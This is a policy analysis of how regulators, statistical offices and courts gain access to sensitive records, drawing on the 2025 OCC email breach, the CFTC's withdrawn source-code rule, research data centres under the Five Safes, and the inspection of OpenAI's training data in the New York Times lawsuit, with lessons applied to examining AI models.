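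In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported a breach involving a "limited number" of email accounts and no sign of any impact on the financial sector. Six weeks later it told Congress that the breach was a major incident. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that examiners used in their work. The OCC's acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" (OCC, 2025). He also promised accountability for any missed internal findings, which suggests that someone at the agency may have noticed the weakness earlier.

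Banks regularly send the OCC reports on their cyber defences and assessments of their vulnerabilities. Some also pass on the contents of national security letters, in which the government secretly demands information for terrorism and espionage investigations. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that, as of mid-April, the OCC had not told banks whether the hacked emails contained anything about their cybersecurity. A list of a bank's unfixed security flaws would help a thief break into its systems. The accounts published that spring describe no such attack.

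### How the banks responded

JPMorgan Chase and BNY paused electronic sharing with the OCC, and Banking Dive reported that Bank of America had done the same. Citigroup kept sharing. Robertson and colleagues note that an OCC order had placed Citigroup under tighter oversight than its peers. A source told Banking Dive that the bank had never sent classified information by email. If Citigroup kept sharing because of the order, a bank already in trouble with its supervisor may be less free to protect itself from the supervisor's poor security.

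Some banks learned the scale of the breach from the press. In June 2025, four financial trade groups, including the securities industry association SIFMA (2025), complained about this to the Treasury. They wrote that banks had followed their usual procedures for risks from outside companies, including disconnecting from the OCC's systems. Meanwhile, some examiners still expected banks to send sensitive files through the existing channels.

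The OCC said its on-site examiners could still see what they needed during the pause, so David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, may have overstated the problem when he told Bloomberg that the pause signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". The examiners were still in the banks because the agency had cancelled its plan to move them out in 2017, for unrelated reasons. An agency that relied entirely on electronic files would have had to wait or accept paper and flash drives, which advisers told S&P Global were less efficient.

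### New rules for highly sensitive files

In July 2026, the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) agreed to keep fewer copies of the most sensitive documents. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives as examples network diagrams, succession plans, technical details of security weaknesses and the detailed results of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a bank's systems.

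The bank tells the examiners which requested files it considers highly sensitive, and the two sides discuss whether the files qualify. Examiners can then read the files at the bank or on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary. They can still take a copy "for the supervisory record" if their superiors approve.

The regulators also promised to notify banks of a breach within 72 hours. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that a binding rule gives banks only 36 hours to report a serious breach of their own, while nobody can enforce the regulators' promise. The 72 hours begin only once the agency has reason to believe a breach has occurred and has worked out which banks it affects. In 2025, two months after finding the intruders, the OCC was still working out which banks were affected, so the 2026 promise would not have required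 it to tell them anything in that time.

The American Bankers Association welcomed the change, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). SIFMA, another banking lobby group, wants to go further. Its *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends that firms keep control of most sensitive material, including board papers, audit results and AI models. Examiners would read it at the firm, over a shared screen or in an application that records what they view and restricts copying. SIFMA also suggests giving examiners summaries, excerpts and screenshots instead of full files. It wants banks to share some secrets only in conversation and to keep detailed network diagrams and penetration test results to themselves.

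These measures reduce what a thief can steal from the agency, but they also give the bank more control over what examiners see. A bank that writes the summary chooses what to leave out, and a screenshot of a spreadsheet doesn't show the formulas. The bank can also record page views to learn which problem the examiners are pursuing. Banks have good security reasons to ask for these measures, though a bank with something to hide would ask for them too.

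### The CFTC's case for access to source code

By 2014, automated systems were on at least one side of more than 60% of US futures trading by volume, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015). The agency wanted to reduce the risk that a faulty program would disrupt the markets. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, stock-index futures and many related products plunged and recovered very quickly, and regulators later warned that an automated sell order could cause such a swing if the program ignored prices. In 2012, a coding error cost the stock-trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

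Records of trades show what a program did, but investigators may need the code to find out why. They need the version that was running at the time, which the firm may since have rewritten. The CFTC therefore proposed that each firm keep a repository of its source code. As Mondaq (2016) describes it, the repository would include an audit trail of who made each change, when and why. The proposal was part of a larger rule, Regulation AT, that also required automatic checks on orders before they reached the market.

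The CFTC proposal treated source code more like ordinary business records. The code would stay at the firm, but any representative of the CFTC or the Department of Justice could ask to inspect it, and the firm would have to produce it promptly, as LexBlog explains. Before the proposal, the agency's access was narrower, and it often negotiated the conditions with the firm, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2015).

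### The firms' objections

Trading firms regarded their code as their most valuable property. Unlike a record of past trades, the code can reveal what a firm will do next. Someone who stole it from the agency, or an official who later joined a competitor, could copy the firm's strategy or trade against it.

The firms also objected to losing the protection of a subpoena. A firm that thinks a subpoena is too broad can contest it before a judge, but a routine request for records is much harder to refuse. Brian Quintenz, a CFTC commissioner when the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020, called this part of it a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

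Commissioner Chris Giancarlo said he knew of no other industry in which the government had "such easy access to a firm's intellectual property and future business strategies", according to DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015). This overlooks banks, whose supervisors often ask for strategic plans, merger details and designs for new products, but the comparison with banks is imperfect because many of the trading firms traded only for themselves and held no customers' money.

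### The revision and withdrawal

The CFTC received 54 comment letters, held a public meeting and then received 19 more letters, all of them expressing concern. In its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), the agency suggested that critics had misunderstood it and that it had never intended to have firms routinely send all their code to a repository run by the agency or a third party. It still narrowed the rule considerably.

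| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision | After withdrawal in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials could get the code | Request by any CFTC or Justice Department representative | Subpoena, or a "special call" approved by the commissioners | Subpoena |
| Firms covered | Thousands, by some critics' estimates | About 120 | None |
| Duty to preserve the code | Yes | Yes | No new duty |

A special call would have required the commissioners, rather than their staff, to approve each demand. The CFTC also promised procedures to protect confidentiality. But a firm still could not have insisted on a subpoena, and the commissioners would have been approving their own agency's demands.

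In June 2020, the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the whole rule. In statements published with the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), Chairman Heath Tarbert called access to code without a subpoena the rule's most problematic part. He also argued that a fixed list of risk controls would soon be out of date. Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, replied that the industry's dislike of a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest. Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far" but still valued its attempt to identify and control risks.

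On the same day, the CFTC proposed a replacement by a vote of 4–1, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). It adopted a final version that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Behnam objected that exchanges already did most of this.

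The replacement for the CFTC proposal avoids the dispute over source code because every order passes through an exchange, which can block a bad order without knowing how the trading program works. An AI developer often sends a model's answers straight to the user, so a regulator that gave up on examining the model would have no comparable outsider to rely on.

### The risk of holding many firms' secrets

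The OCC supervises more than 1,000 banks. An attacker who wanted their confidential information would normally have to breach each bank separately, but a single OCC account gave access to the mailboxes of people who supervised many of them. In their letter to the Treasury, the trade groups call agency systems "concentrated repositories" for this reason.

A simple calculation shows how this could work with AI models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 2% chance per year of losing its model weights to a thief. An agency then takes copies of all five models and has the same 2% chance of a break-in. Each developer's risk nearly doubles, because a thief can now steal its model from either place:

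1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 3.96%

The chance of losing all five models in one year rises far more when the agency holds copies, from about 3 in a billion, if the thefts are independent, to about 2%, because one break-in at the agency is enough. A store of five leading models would also attract more determined thieves than any one developer, so the agency would need better security than the developers to keep its risk at 2%. Even perfect security at the agency would only return the risk to its level without the agency, since the developers keep their own copies.

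The agency controls the security of its copies, but the firms bear much of the loss if that security fails. Banks could not inspect the OCC's email system, which a contractor managed. They can drop a careless supplier but not their supervisor, so pausing their uploads was about the most they could do. In their 2025 letter, the trade groups asked that agencies meet the security standards they impose on banks, and that experienced bank examiners review the agencies' systems. An AI regulator could accept both conditions before taking custody of anything.

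Even if the weights stayed with the developers, examiners would still email one another about weaknesses in each developer's security and about prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A thief could use the emails about security to steal the weights, and the emails about prompts to misuse a model already on the market.

### What a fixed copy is worth

The main advantage of transfer is that the firm can no longer change the evidence. If examiners read a file over a shared screen, the bank can edit it the next day, and the examiners have only their notes to show what it said. With a copy, a second examiner can redo the calculation, and a court can see the same document the first examiner saw. Bank regulators keep this advantage for the documents that matter most, because they have the right to take a copy after reading a file at the bank.

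The audit trail in Regulation AT would have provided some of the same protection without a transfer. But the firm would have controlled the repository, and a dishonest firm might have altered the audit trail along with the code.

An agency could guard against this by asking for a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. If the developer later produced a different version of the file, its hash would not match. A stolen hash would be useless to a thief, but examiners can't run tests on it. If the developer deleted the file, the agency could prove that it had existed but would have nothing to examine.

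### Why model weights are different

Stolen emails lose value as banks repair the security holes and announce the merger plans described in them. Stolen trading code may also stop being useful as markets change, and a thief needs money and a fast connection to an exchange to profit from it. But a thief with suitable hardware can run stolen model weights immediately, and the developer can't recall or repair the copy. Newer models may reduce the copy's commercial value, but it remains just as capable of helping with an attack.

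Prompt notice of a breach is therefore less useful to an AI developer than to a bank. A bank that hears within 72 hours can change its passwords and fix the weaknesses described in the stolen report. A developer can warn the likely victims, but it can't disable the stolen model.

Weights are in one respect easier to protect than email, because staff need email every day on ordinary office computers, whereas an agency could keep weights on a few isolated machines with security designed for them. The OCC breach is therefore weak evidence about how well a specialised facility would protect weights, though it is a good reason not to keep anything dangerous in an office system.

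For an AI regulator, the best records to transfer are those that a developer could easily edit and whose theft would do limited harm, such as the minutes of release meetings. Weights and detailed security reports are better left with the developer unless the regulator has a facility built to hold them. The same may be true of some test logs, because the logs of a biological weapons test could contain the answers that the test was meant to detect.

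## Research data centres and the Five Safes

Statistical offices face the reverse of the bank regulators' problem, because they hold the sensitive records and outsiders want to analyse them. An economist may need individual tax returns to see who gained from a tax cut, and an epidemiologist may need health records to find a drug's long-term side effects. The people in those records often gave their details on a promise of confidentiality. In the US, disclosing someone's census answers is a crime. A leak could also make people less willing to answer the next survey.

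Many offices therefore run research data centres, where approved researchers can analyse the records but not take them away. The US network had 37 centres in February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service. ONS reported 868 current projects there in July 2026, and its catalogue listed 149 datasets.

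### The five questions

*Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, describes a framework that many centres use to plan access. The framework began in 2003 as a way to explain a new data laboratory to the board of the ONS, and it splits a decision about access into five questions. The table shows how the answers differ between a file that anyone can download and a data centre.

| | Question | Public download | Research data centre |
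|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | No check | Officials approve each project |
| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted? | Open to anyone | Vetting and training |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Any computer | Controlled terminals |
| Safe data | Could the data identify someone? | Little detail left | Names removed, most detail kept |
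| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | No check | Staff check every result |

"Safe" is a matter of degree, and Desai and colleagues advise answering each of the five questions separately. Whether a study is a proper use of health records, for example, shouldn't depend on whether a secure room is available. Officials must then judge the five answers together, because strength in one can offset weakness in another. An office can't control who downloads a public file, so it must remove enough detail to make the file safe by itself. A data centre can leave the detail in because it controls the projects, people, setting and outputs. Desai and colleagues would reduce the detail only as a last resort, since each variable removed makes some research impossible.

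On people, Desai and colleagues advise worrying less about spies and more about honest users. Most misuse by academics comes from mistakes, and most of the rest comes from researchers who ignore rules they find inconvenient. Some rules make this more likely. In one case, researchers had to destroy every copy of a dataset at the end of a project, including backups, so they uploaded it each working day and removed it before the overnight backup ran. Desai and colleagues knew of no statistical office that had prosecuted a researcher for misuse. They think researchers take the loss of access or funding more seriously than the threat of prison.

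### A visit to a data centre

An economist who wants to use confidential US records to study hiring by small firms first contacts the administrator of a nearby research data centre, who will probably ask for a proposal of two or three pages. According to the Census Bureau's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), the proposal should cover the research questions, datasets, methods and planned results. The project also has to benefit the Census Bureau's programmes, for instance by improving its data.

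The economist then goes through a background investigation, gives fingerprints and takes an oath of confidentiality, as the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* sets out. The duty lasts for life. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' (FSRDC) *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for disclosure as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

In the lab, researchers work at terminals with no hard drive, email or internet connection. Each terminal displays a desktop that runs on servers in Maryland and sends back only keystrokes and mouse movements, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*. Security cameras cover the room, and Census Bureau staff monitor each user's activity. Researchers can't bring in laptops or USB drives. They can listen to music they have already downloaded to a phone, but their handwritten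 notes have to stay in the room. Outside the lab, they can't discuss uncleared results, including whether an effect was positive or negative, even with a colleague on the same project who has taken the same oath.

To take out a table, the economist submits it with a memo and the number of people or firms behind each figure. The centre's administrator and then a disclosure avoidance officer check the request, and the officer can refer difficult cases to a review board. If the request passes, the Census Bureau emails the economist the table. The 2026 handbook advises allowing at least six weeks for this, down from eight in FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024). Researchers who need only the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant can use a quicker review, which takes about a week according to the 2024 guide.

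The UK process is similar. According to ONS, researchers take a free course and pass a test, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits each project. They can work in secure rooms at two ONS offices or in SafePods, small secure rooms mostly at universities. Two independent checkers review every output by hand, according to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*, which describes a trial of partly automated checking. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* adds that checkers make sure the output fits the project's aims.

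### How two harmless tables can reveal an income

By default, the UK service blocks any count below 10, according to the Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026). But a minimum count isn't enough by itself. Suppose a town has 11 doctors and a researcher asks to release two averages.

| Group | Doctors | Average income | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
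| All doctors | 11 | £92,000 | £1,012,000 |
| Doctors under 65 | 10 | £80,000 | £800,000 |

Each average covers at least 10 people and reveals nobody's income. But only one doctor is 65 or older, and anyone with both averages can subtract one total from the other:

(11 × £92,000) − (10 × £80,000) = £212,000

That is the oldest doctor's income, and many people in the town will know who the oldest doctor is.

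FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) calls the group left over after subtraction an "implicit sample". Researchers must report its size as if they had asked for a table about it. Here the size is one, so a checker would refuse the request. The subtraction works only if one group lies entirely inside the other, because otherwise the difference between the totals doesn't belong to any actual group of people.

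Rounding helps if it is coarse enough. If the researcher rounds both averages to the nearest £1,000, a reader can still tell that the doctor earns between £201,500 and £222,500. Rounding to the nearest £10,000 widens the range to between £85,000 and £295,000. A checker can also withhold one of the averages. For data on children in need, the Department for Education makes researchers hide a second number if readers could otherwise use the total to work out one that is already hidden.

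The two averages can come from different requests. One may be in a paper that another team published years ago, so US researchers must also look for overlaps with earlier releases and other projects, a task that becomes harder with every release.

Offices differ in how strictly they apply such rules. Fixed rules are quick to check, but they can block harmless results and let through harmful ones that meet the threshold. Desai and colleagues prefer to train researchers and let a skilled checker approve results that break the rules or reject results that meet them. They cite an estimate that the first system of this kind cost about a tenth as much to run as comparable European ones. The UK service follows this approach, so a researcher can argue that a count below 10 is harmless, but the data's owner must agree.

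### Waiting times, breaches and remote access

In the year to September 2026, UK applicants waited a median of 50 working days for approval. After approval, the median wait for the data was another 17 working days, according to ONS. In the US, 16 statistical agencies and units have to use a shared application system, which received 317 applications in 2025. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) reports an average review time of 53 days for applications to one agency and 129 days for those involving several.

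Those averages don't show a more serious problem, which is that agencies sometimes suspend access. Four US agencies paused or postponed applications or withdrew datasets in 2025, mostly because they were short of staff or money. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all but six datasets and cancelled nearly all the projects that were using the suspended ones. Researchers who work in the holder's facility have no copy of the data, so they can lose everything they have started when the holder runs out of staff.

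There is less evidence on how well the centres protect people. Desai and colleagues describe accidental breaches as almost non-existent, which is encouraging, but they helped to build and promote this approach. Breaches can also be hard to notice. For example, two published averages can together reveal one person's data, and this may go unnoticed until someone compares them.

The US and the UK now let some researchers work from home. US researchers have to start in a lab. They must then choose one workspace at home and let staff inspect it by video at least once a year, according to the Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*. As of April 2025, six federal bodies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, didn't allow home access. In the UK, each dataset's owner decides whether to allow it, and a project that uses several datasets must follow the strictest owner's decision.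 ONS forbids access from abroad. ADR UK's *Data access across the UK* reports that the number of organisations with agreements for office or home access rose by 20 in a year.

Researchers working from home can't download files, because the data stay on the office's servers, but they could photograph the screen. Vetting, training and monitoring have to make up for the weaker setting. The loss of security may be smaller than it seems because, in the experience of Desai and colleagues, staff seldom monitor the cameras in secure rooms regularly and can supervise researchers much better with electronic logs.

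Desai and colleagues concede that the Five Safes framework is only a structure for discussion, and two careful officials could reach different answers with it. Officials may also choose the safest option on all five questions and turn down valuable research, because they rarely consider what society loses when they refuse. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, ask whether a project's purpose should be considered separately from the other four. There is good reason to separate it, because tighter security can't make an improper use acceptable.

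### Taking a trained model out of the centre

Researchers can use machine learning in the UK service, but they can take out only fixed results such as tables, charts, reports and code. ONS doesn't let them export trained models, which may contain personal data.

A simple regression reduces thousands of people to a few numbers, so it rarely reveals much about any one of them. A machine-learning model may have more parameters than there are people in the data, so it can store details about individuals. For example, a decision tree that predicts income sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions. If only one person is left at the end of a branch, the prediction there is that person's actual income. A nearest-neighbour model carries more risk because it stores the original records and looks up the most similar ones.

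A checker can read a table but can't tell which of a model's million parameters describe a particular patient. The US guides warn that the risk of reconstructing the original records grows as researchers release more results about the same people, and anyone who takes a model out of the centre can query it for new results without limit.

The ban on exports avoids this risk, but it also stops a hospital from using a model trained in the service to decide which patients need early treatment.

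An AI regulator would face the same problem with the models it examines. If a developer trained a model on personal data, transferring the weights could also transfer some of that data. If examiners retrain a copy of the model during a test, the new version needs as much protection as the original.

### Why an AI developer shouldn't check the outputs

Most of the framework applies to examining an AI model. A regulator could define the purpose of the examination, vet the examiners and have them work on machines with no internet connection. It could remove details they don't need, such as users' names in chat logs. It couldn't do much to make the model safer, because examiners often need the version without safeguards, so the other controls would have to be stronger.

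Output checking can't carry over unchanged. In a research data centre, the data holder checks what leaves, mainly to protect the people in the records. The Census Bureau usually has little reason to mind what an economist concludes about small firms. If an AI developer did the checking, it could censor findings about its own model by blocking an embarrassing result as a trade secret or making repeated requests for clarification. Even an honest six-week review might end after the model was already on sale.

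Data centres have a milder form of this conflict. Desai and colleagues ask what should happen when a project's results criticise the data's owner, but don't settle it. Researchers need the Department for Education's written consent to publish analysis of data on children in need or in care, unless the project's terms already permit publication. Such research could easily reflect badly on the department.

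Some ordinary rules of data centres would also harm an examination. The Census Bureau won't release results outside a project's approved scope. That is reasonable for an economist, but an examiner who came to test for biological risks and found the model deceiving its users would need to report the deception too. The Bureau also decides which researchers to admit, whereas a regulator's examiners would need a legal right to enter.

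The holder controls what enters as well as what leaves. Researchers at the US centres can't load their own data, so they send it to staff, who upload it for them. If an AI developer handled examiners' uploads this way, it would see their test questions in advance. The UK service doesn't let researchers bring in machine-learning models. The same rule at an AI developer would keep out a model that the examiners had built to grade thousands of answers.

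### Dividing the checker's role

A regulator can decide separately what reaches the agency and what the public sees. Examiners who had sworn an oath like the Census Bureau's could send their conclusions straight to the agency. The developer could then ask for redactions in the public version, but the agency would make the final decision. OpenAI had the right to redact the outside report on the Hugging Face incident, but under this arrangement a regulator would still have read the full text.

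A rule could bar examiners from copying weights while always allowing them to report their conclusions. A bandwidth limit of the kind used to protect weights from theft could enforce this rule without delaying the findings. A ten-page report is roughly 30 kilobytes of plain text, so a trillion-parameter model is as large as about 67 million reports. The limit wouldn't stop a short secret from getting out, such as a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards or an important detail of the training method.

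Different outputs could therefore follow different routes.

| What the examiner wants to take out | Main risk | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| A conclusion, such as "the model failed the test" | Embarrassment for the developer | Goes straight to the agency |
| Overall test scores | Small | Go straight to the agency |
| Transcripts of dangerous answers | Help for an attacker | A neutral checker decides; agency staff can read them on site |
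| Code or details of the training method | Loss of trade secrets | A neutral checker decides |
| Weights, including retrained copies | Theft of the model | Stay in the secure setting |

This would resemble the quick US review for the direction of an effect. The agency would learn at once that a model had failed and could receive the supporting transcripts after a check.

Specialised hardware and the secure rooms used in lawsuits can enforce limits on copying, but somebody still has to check which findings may leave. This checker would need to be independent of both the developer and the examiners. The regulator could appoint one and pay for the work from a levy on all developers, so that no single developer could end the contract. The developer could object to a release but not veto it. The checker would have to decide by a deadline, explain each refusal in writing and keep the blocked material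 in the secure setting, where a judge could review it.

Finding such people could be difficult, because they would have to know enough about AI to recognise a trade secret but have no ties to the developer or its competitors.

They would also have to check whether someone could learn confidential information by subtracting a figure in one report from a figure in another. If one report gave the total computing power a developer had used for training in a year and another gave the amount used for its released models, a competitor could work out how much the developer had used for its unreleased models.

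## Court-ordered inspection of OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles to train AI models. The Daily News and other publishers brought similar suits. To prove their case, the publishers had to find their articles in OpenAI's training data, and they did much of the searching on computers that OpenAI supplied and ran. Staff at a research data centre usually want visiting researchers to succeed, but in a lawsuit, the side that holds the data would rather the other side found nothing.

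Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, in a stage called discovery. The publishers wanted OpenAI to search its data and list their articles, but OpenAI invited them to search it themselves. At a hearing in September 2024, it told the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. Wang questioned why the publishers would be better at searching it, but ordered OpenAI to set up a controlled environment for them, according to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' later motion for sanctions.

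In its part of a joint letter with News Plaintiffs to Wang that November, OpenAI called several hundred terabytes of text "far too voluminous to produce". Size alone is a weak reason not to transfer data, since a 10-gigabit link could carry 300 terabytes in under three days. Security is a better reason, but it doesn't always rule out a transfer. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in a related case brought by book authors in California, a judge ordered OpenAI in early 2025 to hand over one complete dataset under a sealed security protocol.

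### The rules of the inspection room

OpenAI had agreed to its first inspection rules in the authors' case in September 2024. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) describes a secured computer at OpenAI's San Francisco office, with no internet or network connection. Visitors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a log. They could take notes but not copy training data into them. TechStory adds that they couldn't bring in phones or cameras, and that OpenAI supervised the transfer of their notes to another device each evening.

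The publishers agreed to their own protocol with OpenAI on 4 October 2024. They also had to work in a room in San Francisco, on OpenAI's laptops. For Microsoft's share of the data, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) contains these rules:

| | Rule for Microsoft's data |
|---|---|
| Place | A secure room at a location Microsoft chooses |
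| Computer | A secured laptop that Microsoft supplies |
| Hours | Business hours, with five days' notice; automated searches can run overnight |
| Software | Basic search tools; inspectors can request others a week ahead, and Microsoft can't refuse unreasonably |
| Notes | Match counts and file names allowed, but no copied training data and no encryption |
| Copies | Limited portions for court papers; Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object |
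| Watching | From outside the room, and only to prevent unauthorised copying |

The inspectors also get an unmonitored room nearby with internet access. Microsoft checks the copies they take out, as staff do at a research data centre. If it objects to a copy, the two sides must discuss it within three business days, and the inspectors can then ask the judge to decide. The order restricts how Microsoft may watch the people in the inspection room, but it doesn't address whether Microsoft may record the searches they run.

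Lawyers adapted these rules from patent cases. In patent disputes over software, the usual order lets the other side's experts read the source code in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection, and print only limited extracts. The law firm Sterne Kessler's guide *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025) notes that most training data protocols mirror such orders. The protocol for Microsoft contains a leftover reference to "Source Code Computers". *Bartz v Anthropic stipulation re training data* (2025) puts Anthropic's code and data under a single set of rules.

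In patent cases, an expert can do most of the work by reading the important parts of a program and taking notes. This approach fits training data badly because nobody can read hundreds of terabytes. The publishers' experts had to write search programs, run them for long periods and store the results. OpenAI built them a virtual machine (a software-based computer running inside a larger one) with enough power for this, and later supplied a second. It also installed hundreds of software tools and tens of gigabytes of the publishers' own data. The experts were in a locked room, but their work was on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could also learn something about their methods from the tools they asked for.

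### Disruptions in the first weeks

By 1 November 2024, the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of their works. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also said OpenAI had refused to install some software, delayed or botched other installations and shut down searches that were still running.

OpenAI blamed the publishers' consultants for overwhelming the file system with malformed searches. It said the disruptions stopped once the consultants managed the machine's resources properly, and that other plaintiffs had inspected the data without trouble. It also said the publishers had requested hundreds of irrelevant tools, including some that didn't exist.

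Both accounts could be partly right, but OpenAI had better evidence about the cause of the failure because it ran the system. It based its diagnosis partly on its own investigation, while the publishers could mainly report what had stopped working.

### The loss of 14 November 2024

Two weeks later, the publishers lost search results on one of the two virtual machines. Their lawyers told Wang that OpenAI engineers had erased all their programs and search results there. The publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November, according to the news report *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*, though not all of that work was lost. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or file names. The publishers wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional, according to MediaPost's *AI Data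 Wipe*.

OpenAI disputed that it had destroyed anything, and still does in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

| | The publishers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | OpenAI engineers erased the data | The publishers requested a change to the machine's setup |
| What was lost | Programs and search results, only partly recovered | The folder structure on a temporary drive, but no actual data |
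| Where the results were | On a machine dedicated to their inspection | On a drive the publishers shouldn't have used for storage |
| Remedy | Redo the work | Re-run the searches |

Much of this disagreement is about wording. A file's name and folder can show which dataset a matching article came from, and without them the match may prove little. So even if the files' contents survived, as OpenAI says, the publishers could still have to repeat the work.

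The dispute about blame is harder to settle. Emails could show what change the publishers requested, but an outsider would need the machine's logs and OpenAI's internal messages to find out what the engineers did and whether anyone warned the publishers about the temporary drive. The publishers had no independent record of the machine to compare with OpenAI's explanation.

In December 2024, the two sides were still arguing over whether the evidence had been deleted or only reformatted, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery; Judge Denies Motion To Compel* (2024). The publishers' 2026 motion describes the incident but cites no ruling on who was at fault. The publishers turned to OpenAI for help and spent another three months negotiating searches for it to run, which made them more dependent on the company they were investigating.

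Simple precautions would have limited the damage. Examiners who work on a developer's machines should copy their results to their own storage every day. If the training data can't leave those machines, a list of file names and match positions may be enough to rebuild the results. Before anyone changes a machine's setup, the developer should save a full copy of its current state and explain in writing what the change will affect. A neutral party should also receive the system logs as the machine produces them, especially if the developer has to switch off its own logging, which the European Commission can require.

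### Searches OpenAI had already run

The publishers now argue that OpenAI could have spared them much of the inspection. In April 2026, they questioned Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified for the company. They say his testimony showed that OpenAI had already searched its training data for their articles in an internal project called Giraffe. OpenAI gave them some of the resulting datasets in June 2025, nine months after telling Wang that it couldn't search efficiently. The public version of their motion blacks out most of the testimony, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the accusation.

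On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI and make it pay for their time in the inspection room and their many cross-country trips. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), and said it had spent millions of dollars on discovery. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), it also argued that the publishers had mischaracterised routine practices.

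The publishers also fought for months to get 78 million ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversation logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In May, OpenAI said the set of 78 million had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers suspect that OpenAI either hid it there or had lost track of it. Either way, they had access to the evidence for a year without knowing it. A regulator that gets access to a developer's machine should also demand an accurate list of what is on it.

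### What a court can do that a regulator may not

To preserve evidence, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users or privacy laws required their deletion (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs anyway. As evidence, they say that OpenAI replaced about a million of the 20 million conversations selected for a sample before handing it over, because the originals were gone. Regulators could check for deletions the same way, by choosing records first and seeing whether any are missing when they collect them later.

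A judge can also reject an inadequate response. OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, or nearly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and in January 2026 OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions.

Courts can make a company's representatives answer questions under oath. Monaco first testified that January, but Wang found that he was badly prepared and that OpenAI's objections had obstructed the questioning. She ordered him to return for another three and a half hours, according to a press report quoted by Currier. The publishers say they learned about the earlier searches in this second session. An examiner who can only request a voluntary interview might have had to accept his first answers.

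Judges can enforce these orders with sanctions. Under the federal rules, a judge can make a disobedient party pay the other side's costs, bar it from using certain evidence or treat disputed facts as proven. If a party destroyed electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to that party. This last penalty requires proof of intent, and the publishers hadn't alleged intent after the November 2024 data loss.

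A company gains little from destroying a document if the court then assumes it would have hurt the company's case. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule and count a safety test as failed if the developer can't produce the log. The rule would need an exception for accidental loss, such as a hard drive failure.

The publishers also had a strong interest in searching thoroughly. They say they filed at least 14 motions and attended 11 hearings before asking for sanctions. A regulator's examiners may have less reason to keep pressing after an evasive answer, especially if they have other companies to visit. But opponents in a lawsuit have reason to present every fault as misconduct, so a neutral party has to hear both sides. An agency could get some of the same benefit by assigning a second team to challenge the developer's claims and having a separate official decide.

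Courts are slow, however. Monaco's second session took place more than two years after the Times sued. In November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI has since replaced all the models they had asked about in 2024, which ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4o.

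## The European Commission's powers of access to AI models

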